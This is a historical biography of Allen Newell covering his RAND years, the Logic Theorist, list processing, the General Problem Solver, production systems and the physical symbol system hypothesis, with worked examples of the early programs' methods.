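# Allen Newell: his career from RAND to Carnegie Mellon and his place in the founding of AI

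## From physics to the study of organisations, 1927–1954

Allen Newell (1927–1992) was an American computer scientist and psychologist who spent most of his career trying to explain the human mind by writing programs that think. He is one of the founders of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly because of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. He wrote it in the mid-1950s with the social scientist Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. According to the encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen*, the Logic Theorist was the only running program shown at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the first meeting devoted to AI.

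He came to the subject fairly late and indirectly. Carnegie Mellon University's *Mind Matters* (1992), a symposium booklet in his honour, reproduces a slide from a December 1991 talk in which he listed his earlier ambitions by age. At 17 he wanted to be a forest ranger, at 19 "a scientist", at 22 an optical engineer, and at 27 an organisational scientist. He turned to computers only during the last of these stages, because he needed simulated radar screens.

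### Bikini, Stanford and Princeton

Newell's father, a professor of radiology at Stanford Medical School, belonged to a team of scientists studying the 1946 nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll. Newell was in the Navy by then, and his father asked for him to join. Newell watched the explosions from a ship full of scientific observers and afterwards drew maps of how the radiation had spread over the atolls. Simon reports in *Allen Newell* (1997), a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, that Newell had no intention of becoming a scientist until this job.

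He finished a physics degree at Stanford in 1949, and his first published paper was on X-ray optics. Physics gave him a firm idea of what a good theory is. In his invitation to the 1992 symposium, he called himself a physical scientist "by imprinting" and said that, for him, good science describes the mechanisms by which some part of the universe behaves.

At Stanford, Newell also encountered George Polya, a mathematician who had written a popular book, *How to Solve It* (1945), about how people find solutions to problems. Polya's subject was heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search towards likely solutions without guaranteeing one. An algorithm guarantees a solution, but many problems have no known algorithm, or only one that would take far too long. Someone who has lost their keys could search the house inch by inch and would eventually find them if they were there, but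 most people try yesterday's coat first. Polya taught heuristics for mathematics, such as looking for a similar problem that you have already solved, or starting from what you want to prove and working backwards.

Newell took every class Polya taught, even the ones on numerical integration. How much he learned from them is uncertain. Simon writes that Newell left Stanford aware that one could study the process of discovery itself. Laird and Rosenbloom, two of Newell's former students, point out in *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992) that his work on his first problem-solving programs contains no reference to Polya. They only suspect an influence that Newell himself did not notice at the time. The missing citations are weak evidence against an influence, since people forget where they learned things, but they make it hard to trace the programs directly to Polya's classes.

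In 1949 Newell began graduate work in mathematics at Princeton, where he also worked as a research associate for Oskar Morgenstern. Morgenstern and John von Neumann had recently invented game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. Pure mathematics did not suit Newell. According to Simon, he wanted a mixture of theory and experiment. He thought for a while about dropping out to raise sheep in New Zealand, though Laird and Rosenbloom don't know how serious he was. After a year he left for a job at the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California.

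### RAND, and the trouble with formal models

RAND was a new kind of institution, a "think tank" of civilian scientists working for the US Air Force. It started as a project in 1945 and became a separate nonprofit corporation in 1948. Its main job was to study intercontinental warfare and recommend cost-effective ways to defend the country (Baum, *The System Builders*, 1981).

RAND gave its staff much freedom. In Norberg's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991), Newell recalled that J. D. Williams, the head of the mathematics division, told him on his first day that he had bought all of Newell's time for the year and was now giving it back. About a hundred consultants came every summer.

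Newell used the time to apply mathematics to organisations. With Joseph Kruskal he wrote two reports, *A Model for Organization Theory* (1950) and *Formulating Precise Concepts in Organization Theory* (1951). Both follow the axiomatic style then fashionable in economics and game theory, in which the author states definitions and assumptions and derives consequences from them.

Newell then spent six weeks in Washington observing a real organisation, the Munitions Board, which was responsible for logistics at the Pentagon. He came back struck by how different the formal models were from what he had seen there. His trip report, *Observations on the Science of Supply* (1951), proposed a programme of research on supply rather than another set of axioms, and Simon describes him as "somewhat disillusioned" with the axiomatic approach.

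Newell next ran experiments on small groups. The psychologist Alex Bavelas had devised a set-up in which people sit behind partitions and communicate only by passing messages, so the experimenter can follow every exchange. Newell built a four-person version and recruited subjects from the people at RAND that summer, including Stephen Kleene, one of the founders of the theory of computation, and the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. The experiments went wrong because the subjects each worked out what the right arrangement had to be and behaved accordingly. Newell decided that the task was too simple. To see how people normally behave in an organisation, he needed a situation so detailed that even very clever subjects could not deduce the right arrangement.

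### The warning station behind the billiard hall

In August 1950 John Kennedy, a psychologist and RAND consultant, proposed that RAND study how groups of people work with complex machinery. RAND founded the Systems Research Laboratory for this purpose in May 1951. By mid-October its staff included Kennedy, the psychologists William Biel and Robert Chapman, and Newell as the mathematician. These dates come from F. N. Marzocco's 1956 internal history, which appears in System Development Corporation's *Some Documents of Historical Interest*.

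The team chose air defence as its test case. The Soviet Union had exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the United States relied on a patchwork of 150 radar stations to detect any bombers. The stations' crews passed information to one another by voice. The team built a near-replica of the station at Tacoma, Washington, in rented space at the back of the Santa Monica Billiard Room, with partial models of three outlying stations that fed it reports.

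In a typical exercise, the researchers started from the flight plans of real air traffic around Washington and added some hostile aircraft. They calculated in advance where every plane would be and what each radar would show. The crew then came on shift, watched the screens, plotted tracks on transparent boards, talked to each other by telephone, picked out the unknown planes, and decided when to send up fighters. Scripts supplied the messages from the outside world. If a fighter reached a bomber, the staff worked out the result of the duel by hand, as Chapman notes in *Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (1957). Working by hand was practical because the crew's decisions had little effect on the rest of the traffic, which could follow its printed schedule. At the end the crew heard how well it had done, and later exercises got harder.

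The laboratory taped all the telephone calls. The researchers studied the recordings to learn how information moved through the crew and where decisions came from. Newell later used a similar method on individuals, asking them to think aloud while they solved problems.

The simulation was convincing. Baum quotes the researchers' account of an officer who slipped off a platform during an attack and broke his leg; the experimenters took ten minutes to notice because the crew had kept working smoothly.

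Four crews went through the laboratory between February 1952 and June 1954, the first consisting of 28 college students and the rest of military men. All four learned to handle far more traffic than they could at the start. Chapman puts the improvement at "several fold" and attributes it to the crews learning which information they could ignore and finding shortcuts through their own procedures. In 1991 Newell remembered the gain as "orders of magnitude". Chapman's figure is safer because he was writing within three years of the last experiment, while Newell was looking back over almost forty. The Air Force was impressed enough to order a national training programme based on the method, and the System Development Corporation grew out of that work.

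For Newell, the important part was that the crews changed how they handled information while their equipment stayed much the same. *The Systems Research Laboratory's Air Defense Experiments*, the team's 1959 report on the work, explains the crews' behaviour by comparing them to an organism adapting to its surroundings.

### Radar maps from a calculator

Newell had to produce the radar pictures. No equipment existed that could make realistic blips move across a screen, so he went to RAND's computing centre to see what the machines there could do.

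In 1951, computing machines did arithmetic, and not very conveniently. RAND owned several IBM card-programmed calculators, which took their instructions from punched cards and came just before the first computers that could hold a program in memory. The IBM 701, a true electronic computer, reached RAND in August 1953, but its memory was unreliable and held only 2,048 words, each roughly one number or instruction. There were no high-level programming languages. People used these machines for long calculations, and few expected them to do anything else.

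At the computing centre Newell met Cliff Shaw, a former actuary turned programmer, whom he remembered as a "non-talking character". They used the calculator to work out successive aircraft positions and print each radar picture on paper, with patterns of 1s and 8s for the blips. The paper moved forward in a backlit box every thirty seconds to imitate a sweep of the radar. An exercise with eight radars needed 1,600 pictures for 100 minutes of air traffic. Baum reports that the roughly 800 flights behind such an exercise required 80,000 punched cards and 1,500 hours of calculation by people and machines.

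Newell and Shaw were struck that the digits on their printouts stood for aeroplanes, not numbers, and that their position on the page mattered. This is the simplest form of symbolic computing, which means using a computer to manipulate symbols that stand for things, rather than only to do arithmetic. Simon writes that he drew the same lesson when he learned of the program.

It was a modest example, though. Placing the blips for a two-hour exercise at a small station took more than a million ordinary arithmetic calculations, so Newell was exaggerating when he told Norberg that he had "never done any numerical computing" in his life. And once the calculator had printed a symbol, it did nothing more with it. The maps showed that the characters in a machine can mean whatever the programmer wants them to mean, but the radar program did not reason with those characters, which would have been a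 much bigger step.

### Meeting Simon

Simon came to the laboratory as a consultant early in 1952. He was already an established social scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (later Carnegie Mellon University), and he had been arguing against economists who assumed that people always make the best possible choice. The biographical chapter *Herbert Simon* describes his alternative, "bounded rationality", which holds that people reason within limits and make mistakes.

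By Simon's account, the two men found common ground within minutes. Both thought that the way to understand decisions in an organisation was to trace who receives information and what they do with it, an approach that makes a radar crew seem a little like a computer. Simon also attributed their quick rapport to a shared fascination with heuristics.

Many others were making similar comparisons. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued in 1943 that networks of neurons carry out logical computations, and Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) had proposed a common science of minds and machines. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon had sketched chess programs, and Simon had described one of his own without building it. At RAND, Merrill Flood's group had made mechanical "turtles" that rolled around the offices and looked for a power socket when their batteries ran low.

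In the summer of 1954, on a drive to watch Air Force exercises, Newell and Simon talked at length about using a computer to simulate human problem solving, and afterwards they went back to studying organisations.

### Selfridge's talk

No more than a few months later, Oliver Selfridge of Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an afternoon seminar to a handful of people at RAND. He and a colleague, G. P. Dinneen, had written a program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. It ran on a test machine that Newell considered "hardly a machine worth talking about".

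The program was primitive, but it worked, and none of the chess proposals had got that far. It also learned, whereas Newell and Shaw's radar program only followed its cards. Newell told Norberg that he understood immediately how a computer could process symbols of any kind and adapt as it went. He walked down to the office of Shaw, who had missed the seminar, and repeated the entire lecture for him. Over the weekend he designed a similar system to model the air-defence crew, and within months he was designing a chess program.

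Newell called this his "conversion experience", and it changed what he worked on for the rest of his life. He also said that he had been "literally primed for it", which seems right given that he had just spent three years recording radar crews and printing simulated aircraft for their displays.

Sources disagree on the date of the seminar. Simon's memoir puts it in September 1954. Newell's 1991 slide has "a Fri afternoon in mid Nov 1954", he had given Norberg the same month half a year earlier, and Laird and Rosenbloom also have a Friday in mid-November. These three accounts are probably not independent, because they all seem to rely on Newell's memory, and Newell (1983) warned that the accuracy of a participant's history is "at least tinged with bias". Even so, mid-November is better supported. Newell attended the seminar, while Simon does not claim to have been there and offers no evidence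 for September. The details of Newell's version are also consistent. A Friday seminar explains why he spent the weekend on his design, and the slide gives his age as 27.7, which is correct for mid-November but not for September, when he was 27.5.

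## The first programs with Simon and Shaw, 1955–1961

Newell's first AI project was a design for a chess program, which he wrote in the months after Selfridge's talk and presented at a computer conference in March 1955. No computer could examine every possible continuation of a chess game, so he relied on heuristics, or rules of thumb. The program would set goals and subgoals, evaluate a position on several scales, and stop searching when it found a move that was good enough. Newell wanted to see whether a collection of such rules could "pull itself up by its bootstraps and learn to play good chess".

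Walter Pitts, who commented on the session, said the other speakers were imitating the nervous system while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". Pitts expected both approaches to produce the same result. Nobody built the chess machine, because the computers of 1955 had too little memory for it.

Before Selfridge's talk, Newell had planned to move to Pittsburgh early in 1955 to study organisations with Simon and take a doctorate in industrial management. He went as planned, but to work on chess instead. RAND kept him on its payroll until 1961 as what Simon calls its "one-man" Pittsburgh outpost. Shaw stayed in Santa Monica with the JOHNNIAC, RAND's new computer, and the three collaborated by telephone, teletype and travel.

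Chess was too hard to start with, so in October 1955 the team turned to geometry and soon afterwards to symbolic logic. In *Executable Archaeology*, a study of the team's early code, Moews and Shrager (2026) write that the team moved to logic because it needs no diagrams. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* gives another reason: Simon happened to own a copy of *Principia Mathematica*.

### The Logic Theorist

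In *Principia Mathematica* (1910–1913), Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The work's second chapter has some sixty theorems about statements that contain "not", "or" and "implies". They follow from five axioms and a definition of "p implies q" as "not-p or q".

A machine can easily check a proof, but finding one is harder because there are endless ways to combine the axioms and most of them don't lead to the theorem. The Logic Theorist therefore worked backwards from the theorem it had to prove towards an axiom or an established theorem.

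The Logic Theorist's simplest method was substitution, which meant replacing the variables in a known theorem to turn it into the one to be proved. Theorem 2.01, "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", says that a statement which implies its own falsehood is false. Its proof needs only substitution and the definition of "implies".

1. Take Axiom 1.2, "(A or A) implies A".
2. Put not-p for A. This gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p".
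3. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p". Rewrite it that way and you have Theorem 2.01.

The program finds the substitution by matching the theorem against the axiom. The theorem ends in not-p and the axiom ends in A, so A must be not-p. The definition then makes the left-hand sides agree.

If substitution failed, the program could try detachment, the rule that B follows from "A" and "A implies B". To prove B, it looked for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then tried to prove A. Moews and Shrager show a later version of the program doing this with Theorem 2.55, "not-p implies ((p or q) implies q)". Theorem 2.53 is "(A or B) implies (not-A implies B)", and its right-hand side matches 2.55 if A is p and B is "(p or q) implies q". That left the program to prove the left-hand side, "p or ((p or q) implies q)", which is Theorem 2.25, a theorem it already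 had.

Chaining uses an intermediate step. To prove "A implies C", the program found a theorem "A implies B" and then tried to prove "B implies C", or found a theorem "B implies C" and then tried to prove "A implies B". For example, "p implies p" follows from "p implies (p or p)" and "(p or p) implies p".

If the program could not solve a new problem by substitution, it applied its other methods to that problem too. This search could continue forever, so the 1956 design stopped taking on new subproblems after about 50 attempts at substitution.

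Simon worked through the program by hand on 15 December 1955 and showed that the scheme was feasible. In January he told a class that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, a student in the class and later a prominent AI researcher, remembered that everyone looked blank. At this stage the machine consisted of Simon's wife, his children and some graduate students, whom he had recruited to act as its components. The JOHNNIAC produced the first computer proof, of Theorem 2.01, on 9 August 1956.

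In experiments published in 1957, the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems. The team let it use every earlier theorem in the book, including those it had failed to prove. The 52 theorems end at 2.64, but the program also found a proof of Theorem 2.85 that was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's. Simon showed the proof to Russell, who "responded with delight". The team wrote it up in January 1958 with "L. T." as the first author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* declined to publish it on the grounds that a new proof of an elementary theorem was not notable.

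### Dartmouth and the "first AI program"

Newell and Simon took the Logic Theorist to Dartmouth in the summer of 1956. The program was fully specified and people had already executed it by hand, but Moews and Shrager point out that it did not yet run completely on any machine. The encyclopedia entry *Newell, Allen* describes it as a running program. Another participant, Trenchard More, also had a theorem-proving program, though it is unclear how developed it was. The Logic Theorist's reception was lukewarm. Simon later recalled that the others paid little attention, and admitted that he and Newell had been fairly arrogant and had not wanted to listen to them either.

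Several AI programs predate the Logic Theorist, so it is wrong to call it the first without qualification, as people often do. Christopher Strachey wrote a draughts (checkers) program in 1951, and Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote another in 1952. Big Think also counts the chess program that Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948. The program that converted Newell in 1954 seems to count too, since it learned to recognise letters.

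Shrager (2026) argues in *Executable Archaeology* that the Logic Theorist deserves its special place because of its purpose. Samuel wanted a program that played draughts well, while Newell, Simon and Shaw wanted to model human thought in many domains. That difference is real, but it supports only the narrower claim that the Logic Theorist was the first AI program for proving theorems and, according to Laird and Rosenbloom, the first that tried to solve problems the way people do.

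### Running the 1956 code

Newell and Simon published the original program in 1956 as a listing of roughly 300 instructions for an abstract machine that nobody had built. The JOHNNIAC ran a rewritten version. In 2026 Moews built an interpreter for the original notation and ran the listing, which people had carried out by hand but probably no computer had run before.

The program needed repairs. One routine tried to replace a variable with an expression that contained the same variable, and so looped forever. The program could also report that it had found a proof, but could not print it.

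The repaired program proved 40 of the 52 theorems. This result makes the 1957 figure of 38 easy to believe, but it isn't a strict replication, because the 1957 program was a different version and the team does not seem to have stated that version's time and memory limits. Both figures fall short of what Newell and Simon expected in May 1956, when they wrote that hand simulations suggested the program would prove the chapter's theorems.

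A later version, which Stefferud (1963) rewrote as a teaching aid in *The Logic Theory Machine*, has a more serious fault, because its chaining rules are incorrect and it sometimes produces invalid proofs. Shrager got this version running first and reported that it proved 16 of 23 theorems. Moews then discovered the error. Shrager's count is probably too high, since it includes Theorem 2.13, which the program "proves" even though Newell, Shaw and Simon had explained that it was beyond the Logic Theorist's methods. Moews and Shrager credit the 1963 version with 33 correct proofs on the full set of 52 theorems.

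### List processing

The programming tools of 1956 suited arithmetic, where a programmer usually knows in advance how many numbers a program must store and can reserve memory for each. Programmers could not do this for the Logic Theorist, because its formulas grew and shrank as it substituted one expression into another, and nobody could predict how many subproblems it would create.

The team's solution was list processing, in which a program stores symbols in linked chains that can grow and change while it runs. Each cell in the chain holds a symbol and the address of the next cell. To lengthen a list, the program takes a spare cell from anywhere in memory and changes an address so that the chain passes through it. A list can contain other lists, which suits formulas that contain other formulas.

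Newell, Shaw and Simon built these ideas into a series of Information Processing Languages, or IPLs. The first existed only on paper, and IPL-II ran the Logic Theorist on the JOHNNIAC. The languages also allowed recursion, in which a routine calls itself, so a program could attack a subproblem with the same routine it was using on the main problem. This flexibility took up memory. Newell thought IPL-III was the most beautiful of the series, but the team had to abandon it because it needed too much memory for a machine that held only about 4,000 words. IPL-V, which first ran in early 1958, became the public standard.

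John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth meeting, began developing the language Lisp at MIT in 1958. He said that IPL-II motivated its list processing. Lisp replaced IPL's awkward notation, which resembled machine code, and added a "garbage collector" that automatically recovers memory the program no longer needs. IPL programmers had to keep track of that memory themselves. After spending months on an IPL interpreter, Shrager concluded that IPL had essentially everything else that Lisp has. But the two improvements clearly mattered to programmers, since IPL had almost died out by the early 1970s and Lisp is still in use after nearly seventy years.

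### A thesis about programs as theories

Newell received his doctorate in 1957 from Carnegie Tech's Graduate School of Industrial Administration. Laird and Rosenbloom report that he made his thesis by stapling together papers on chess and the Logic Theorist. Simon said he never regarded Newell as his student, since Newell arrived with five years of research behind him and "needed colleagues more than teachers".

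Carnegie Mellon University's symposium booklet reprints part of the thesis, *Information Processing: A New Technique for the Behavioral Sciences*. Newell regarded a program as a precise theory of how someone behaves, and insisted that he was not drawing an analogy between people and computers. The computer only worked out what the theory implied, as it would for a theory in physics. He held that one could write such theories "even if computers never existed", but conceded that programs are harder to analyse mathematically than the differential equations physicists use.

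A program offered as a theory of human thinking has to be tested against people. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that such a theory should predict how well a person does on a task, explain the processes involved, and predict the incidental things that happen along the way. By this standard, a program that gets the right answers by processes people don't use would fail.

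Simon estimated that a single step of thought takes a few hundred milliseconds, but psychologists had few ways to collect even one observation per second. To get more detailed evidence, the team asked people to think aloud while solving problems. A transcript of what a person says is called a thinking-aloud protocol. The method looked like introspection, which psychologists had discredited fifty years earlier, so the team had to show that it was different and work out when it could be trusted. By early 1957 they were running experiments with it.

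One task was a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit and DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. The subject knows D is 5. Two 5s make 10, so T is 0, with 1 to carry. In one protocol the subject then wonders whether R is 7, and works out that L would be 3 and G 1 or 2. Newell and Simon drew each protocol as a graph of these steps, including the dead ends, and could compare the graph with a program's behaviour. They did this slow work themselves because Newell believed the important insights came only from handling the data.

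### The General Problem Solver

The protocols showed that the Logic Theorist did not model people well enough. Human subjects were more goal-directed, choosing each step by considering how it would help them reach their goal. In the summer of 1957 Newell and Simon derived the idea of means-ends analysis from one subject's protocol on logic problems. One subject is weak evidence for a general law of thought, but they saw the same pattern in other protocols.

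Means-ends analysis means finding a difference between the present situation and the goal, then choosing an operator (an available action) that reduces it. Laird and Rosenbloom illustrate it with a trip from Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh to an office in Menlo Park, California:

1. The main difference is more than 2,000 miles. The operator that best reduces it is a commercial flight.
2. The traveller cannot take the flight yet, because they are not at the airport and have no ticket. Removing these obstacles becomes a new problem.
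3. For this smaller problem, the difference is the distance to the airport. A taxi reduces it, but the traveller may first have to walk to the door.
4. Once the traveller has a ticket and is at the airport, they can fly. They then compare their new position with the goal, and a drive covers the remaining miles.

The problem space consists of every place the traveller could be and the ways of getting from one place to another. If tickets and money matter, they belong in the space too. The problem solver generates these situations as it goes and visits only a few, so nobody has to write them all out in advance. The choice of space can make a problem much easier or harder. In the letter puzzle, it helps to keep track of the carries and of which digits must be odd or even.

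The team turned this into a program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They drew the first flowchart in October 1957, and *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described the program the following year. The Logic Theorist's methods were all specific to logic. In GPS, the team separated the problem-solving method from the description of the task, so it could work on many tasks. They later added a planning method that solved a simplified version of the problem first and then filled in the details, as their subjects often did. People still switched between the plan and the details more freely than the program could.

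GPS had two main failings. It tended to create subgoals within subgoals until it was in what Simon called a "deep pit", and the top levels of the program then had no way to regain control. These problems later led Newell towards production systems, which are programs made of independent if-then rules.

The other failing did more to weaken GPS's claim to be general. A programmer had to supply the problem space, the operators, and usually the information about which operators reduced which differences. Someone had already decided that tickets matter for the trip and the colour of the taxi doesn't, and such decisions are often a large part of solving a problem. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports an impressive use of GPS by Geoffrey Clarkson of MIT, who predicted which shares an investment officer would choose and how many of each. But Clarkson first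 studied how the officer worked and put the steps into a program.

### The ten-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet speech at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to solve planning problems. Simon and Newell published the speech as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), so Newell shares responsibility for its predictions.

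The speech was about problems that the audience's methods could not handle. An executive who drafts a sick-leave policy, for example, is looking for words rather than numbers. Simon said that heuristic programs would be able to deal with such problems. He warned that there were still very few successful examples, but then announced that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create". In the "visible future", he said, they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He made four forecasts for the next ten years:

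- "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules keep it out;
- a computer "will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a computer will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value";
- most psychological theories will be computer programs, or descriptions in words of what such programs are like.

Richard Bellman, a prominent mathematician and colleague of Newell's at RAND, was not impressed by Simon and Newell's forecasts. In *Letter to the Editor*, Bellman (1958) offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions". Simon and Newell (1958), in their own *Letter to the Editor*, summed up his view of the forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered each charge. Simon still stood by the forecasts when Burck wrote about them in 1964, three years before they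 were due.

The criticism lasted for decades. In *The New York Review of Books* in 1983, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum used the "machines that think" passage as his example of the field's boasting and called the ambition "absurd". Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI and a friend of Simon's, suggests in *Herbert Simon* that these forecasts may be part of what critics meant by AI's "failed promises". She did not find Simon's later explanation entirely convincing.

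The critics were right about the schedule, since the chess forecast came true thirty years late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1957 and 1958 never played very well. Called NSS after their initials, it borrowed from Newell's 1955 design and was designed to imitate human players. In 1964 Samuel still thought that no chess program was much better than an advanced novice.

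The theorem forecast came true at about the same time, at least on a generous reading. In 1996 EQP, a program William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. A mathematician had posed the conjecture, so the program found only the proof, and the theorem's importance is debatable. The Logic Theorist's earlier work on 2.85 did not fulfil the forecast, because it was a new proof of an old and elementary theorem.

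The music forecast has no clear date of fulfillment, because that depends on which critics you ask. Simon told his audience that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music and that a competent judge had found the results "aesthetically interesting", a much lower standard than the one in his forecast.

The psychology forecast has not come true. Most theories in psychology are still verbal or statistical, although many psychologists did start to describe thinking as information processing, and some wrote programs of their own. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote Simon defending the idea behind the forecast, that a program which simulates thought is as much a theory as a set of equations in physics.

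## Carnegie Mellon, the Turing Award and the "Fairy Tales" speech, 1961–1979

In 1961 Newell left RAND's payroll and became an institute professor at Carnegie Tech. He had already lived in Pittsburgh for six years, though *In Pursuit of Mind* mentions that he was tempted to go back to RAND and California. As a young man he had believed that think tanks were the research organisations of the future, but Simon writes that Newell gradually came to think universities could renew themselves more easily than independent laboratories could. He also skipped the junior ranks, and later claimed that never being an assistant professor was one of the smartest things he ever did.

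### The department and the diversions

Carnegie Tech's first computer had arrived in about 1956, along with Alan Perlis, a specialist in programming languages. In 1961 four departments agreed to run an informal graduate programme in computer science. Newell, Perlis and Simon pushed to turn it into a department. The department opened in 1965, two years before Carnegie Tech became Carnegie Mellon University.

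Newell helped choose the curriculum and equipment. He and Perlis also won the department's core funding, a series of large grants from ARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. Newell had got used to big budgets at RAND, and Simon said Newell taught him "how to position the decimal point in a research proposal". Critics repeatedly attacked ARPA's support for AI, so Newell spent a large part of his life writing proposals and defending budgets. He resented the lost time but kept doing it.

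Newell described several other projects as "diversions" from the study of the mind. In about 1968 the computer designer Gordon Bell asked him to help write a book, *Computer Structures* (1971), which introduced two notations for comparing computers, one for their large components and one for their instructions. In 1971 Newell chaired a study of speech recognition for ARPA, which chose him because he did no speech research and was therefore neutral. His report led to a major research programme. From 1973 he consulted at Xerox PARC, a research centre in Palo Alto, where he and two former students, Stuart Card and Thomas Moran, applied psychology to the design of computer interfaces. The three aimed to predict the time a routine task takes to within 20 per cent, and their methods could estimate when a mouse would be faster than a keyboard command.

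### Human Problem Solving

Newell and Simon started writing *Human Problem Solving* in the late 1950s and published it in 1972. It brought together their thinking-aloud protocols, the General Problem Solver and their newer work on if-then rules. They argued that people solve problems by heuristic search through a problem space, and that the structure of the task explains much of how people behave.

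The letter puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, with D given as 5, is a good example. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, but someone who pays attention to the carries barely has to search:

1. In the rightmost column, 5 + 5 is 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over.
2. In the next column, L + L + 1 gives R, so R is odd. In the leftmost column, 5 + G gives R, so R is more than 5. It must be 7 or 9.
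3. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O. That works only if E is 0, or if E is 9 with a carry coming in. T is already 0, so E is 9 and R is 7.
4. That column also carries 1 to the leftmost one, where 5 + G + 1 is now 7. G is 1.
5. A + A gives 9, which needs a carry. So A is 4, and L + L + 1 has to be 17 rather than 7. L is 8.
6. Only 2, 3 and 6 remain. N + 7 must end in B and carry 1, so N is 6, B is 3 and O is 2.

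The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970.

Real protocols include wrong turns, which Newell and Simon wanted to explain as well as the successes. The subject who supposed that R was 7 and worked out that L would be 3 had done the arithmetic correctly, since 3 + 3 + 1 is 7, but that leaves no carry for the two As. The evidence is limited because the puzzle has fixed rules and one right answer, while much ordinary problem solving consists of deciding what the problem is.

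### From protocols to if-then rules

The letter puzzle also exposed a limit of means-ends analysis. Subjects often acted on something they noticed about the current situation instead of choosing a step by comparing their position with the goal.

Newell took the graph of a subject's steps, and at each point he wrote down the operator the subject had used and the conditions that held at the time. When he gathered these pairs together, he had a list of if-then rules. For this puzzle, two of them might be:

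- if you know both digits in a column and the carry coming in, add them;
- if a column adds a letter to itself and a carry of 1 comes in, the result is odd.

The result was a production system. The logician Emil Post had used "productions" in 1943, and Robert Floyd had used them in work on algorithms, but Newell and Simon were the first to apply them to AI and to models of thought. *In Pursuit of Mind* reproduces a toy example that Newell published in 1973. It has four rules:

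1. If AA and BB are in working memory, mark AA as old.
2. If CC and BB are in working memory, print "HI".
3. If DD and an item that starts with EE are in working memory, add BB.
4. If AA is in working memory, add CC and DD.

Working memory holds five items. New and recently used items go to the front, and items at the back drop out. If several rules match, the lowest-numbered one runs.

| Step | Working memory | Rule that acts | Result |
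|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AA, QQ, (EE FF), RR, SS | 4 | Adds CC and DD; RR and SS drop out |
| 2 | DD, CC, AA, QQ, (EE FF) | 3 | Adds BB; QQ drops out |
| 3 | BB, DD, (EE FF), CC, AA | 1 | Marks AA as old |
| 4 | (old AA), BB, DD, (EE FF), CC | 2 | Prints "HI" |
| 5 | CC, BB, (old AA), DD, (EE FF) | 2 | Prints "HI" again, and so on forever |

Rule 3 runs after rule 4 because rule 4 has put DD into memory, with no instruction specifying that order. Checking every rule at every step offered a way to avoid GPS's runaway subgoals. But the toy system also gets stuck, because rule 2 always matches and always takes priority over rule 3. How to choose between matching rules was a serious design question, and Newell's group built a series of experimental languages in the early 1970s to study this and other design choices.

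The idea spread quickly. Newell lectured on it at Stanford in 1967, and Edward Feigenbaum and Bruce Buchanan then used rules to hold the chemical knowledge in their program DENDRAL, the ancestor of the "expert systems" of the 1980s. In 1975 Newell began a project to build systems with very large numbers of rules, and his group soon decided that people should teach the system by instruction instead of programming each rule. None of the resulting programs grew to a reasonable size or could take general instructions, and Newell called the project "a first-class failure". One member, John McDermott, then wrote R1, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation and was one of the first AI programs in daily commercial use.

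*Human Problem Solving* was Newell and Simon's last big project together. They had not quarrelled, and they still talked every week until a few days before Newell's death. Simon explains that they worked with different students and had different views about which research would be most productive. Simon went on writing separate programs that each simulated some range of human behaviour, while Newell wanted to find the fixed mechanisms underlying all of it.

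### The physical symbol system hypothesis

On 20 October 1975 Newell and Simon received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on AI, human psychology and list processing. Their joint lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), set out a general claim about what intelligence requires.

They defined a symbol as a physical pattern that can be part of a larger structure, which they called an expression. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds expressions and has processes to create, change, copy and destroy them. Two further properties are essential:

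- **Designation:** an expression designates an object if it lets the system affect that object, or behave in ways that depend on it.
- **Interpretation:** if an expression designates a process, the system can carry that process out.

A list cell that holds the address of another list is a simple case of designation, because the program can use the address to reach that list. Newell and Simon noted that the kind of system they had defined closely resembles any general-purpose computer.

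Their hypothesis was that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", by which they meant intelligence of roughly the same scope as human action. This makes two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Sufficiency means that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. Necessity means that any system with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

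Newell and Simon said that the hypothesis could be false and that only evidence could settle it. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, from which doctors knew what kind of cause to look for before anyone had identified most of the germs. They cited twenty years of AI programs as evidence for sufficiency. Their case for necessity rested on programs that modelled human thinking and on the lack of any rival theory as specific as theirs.

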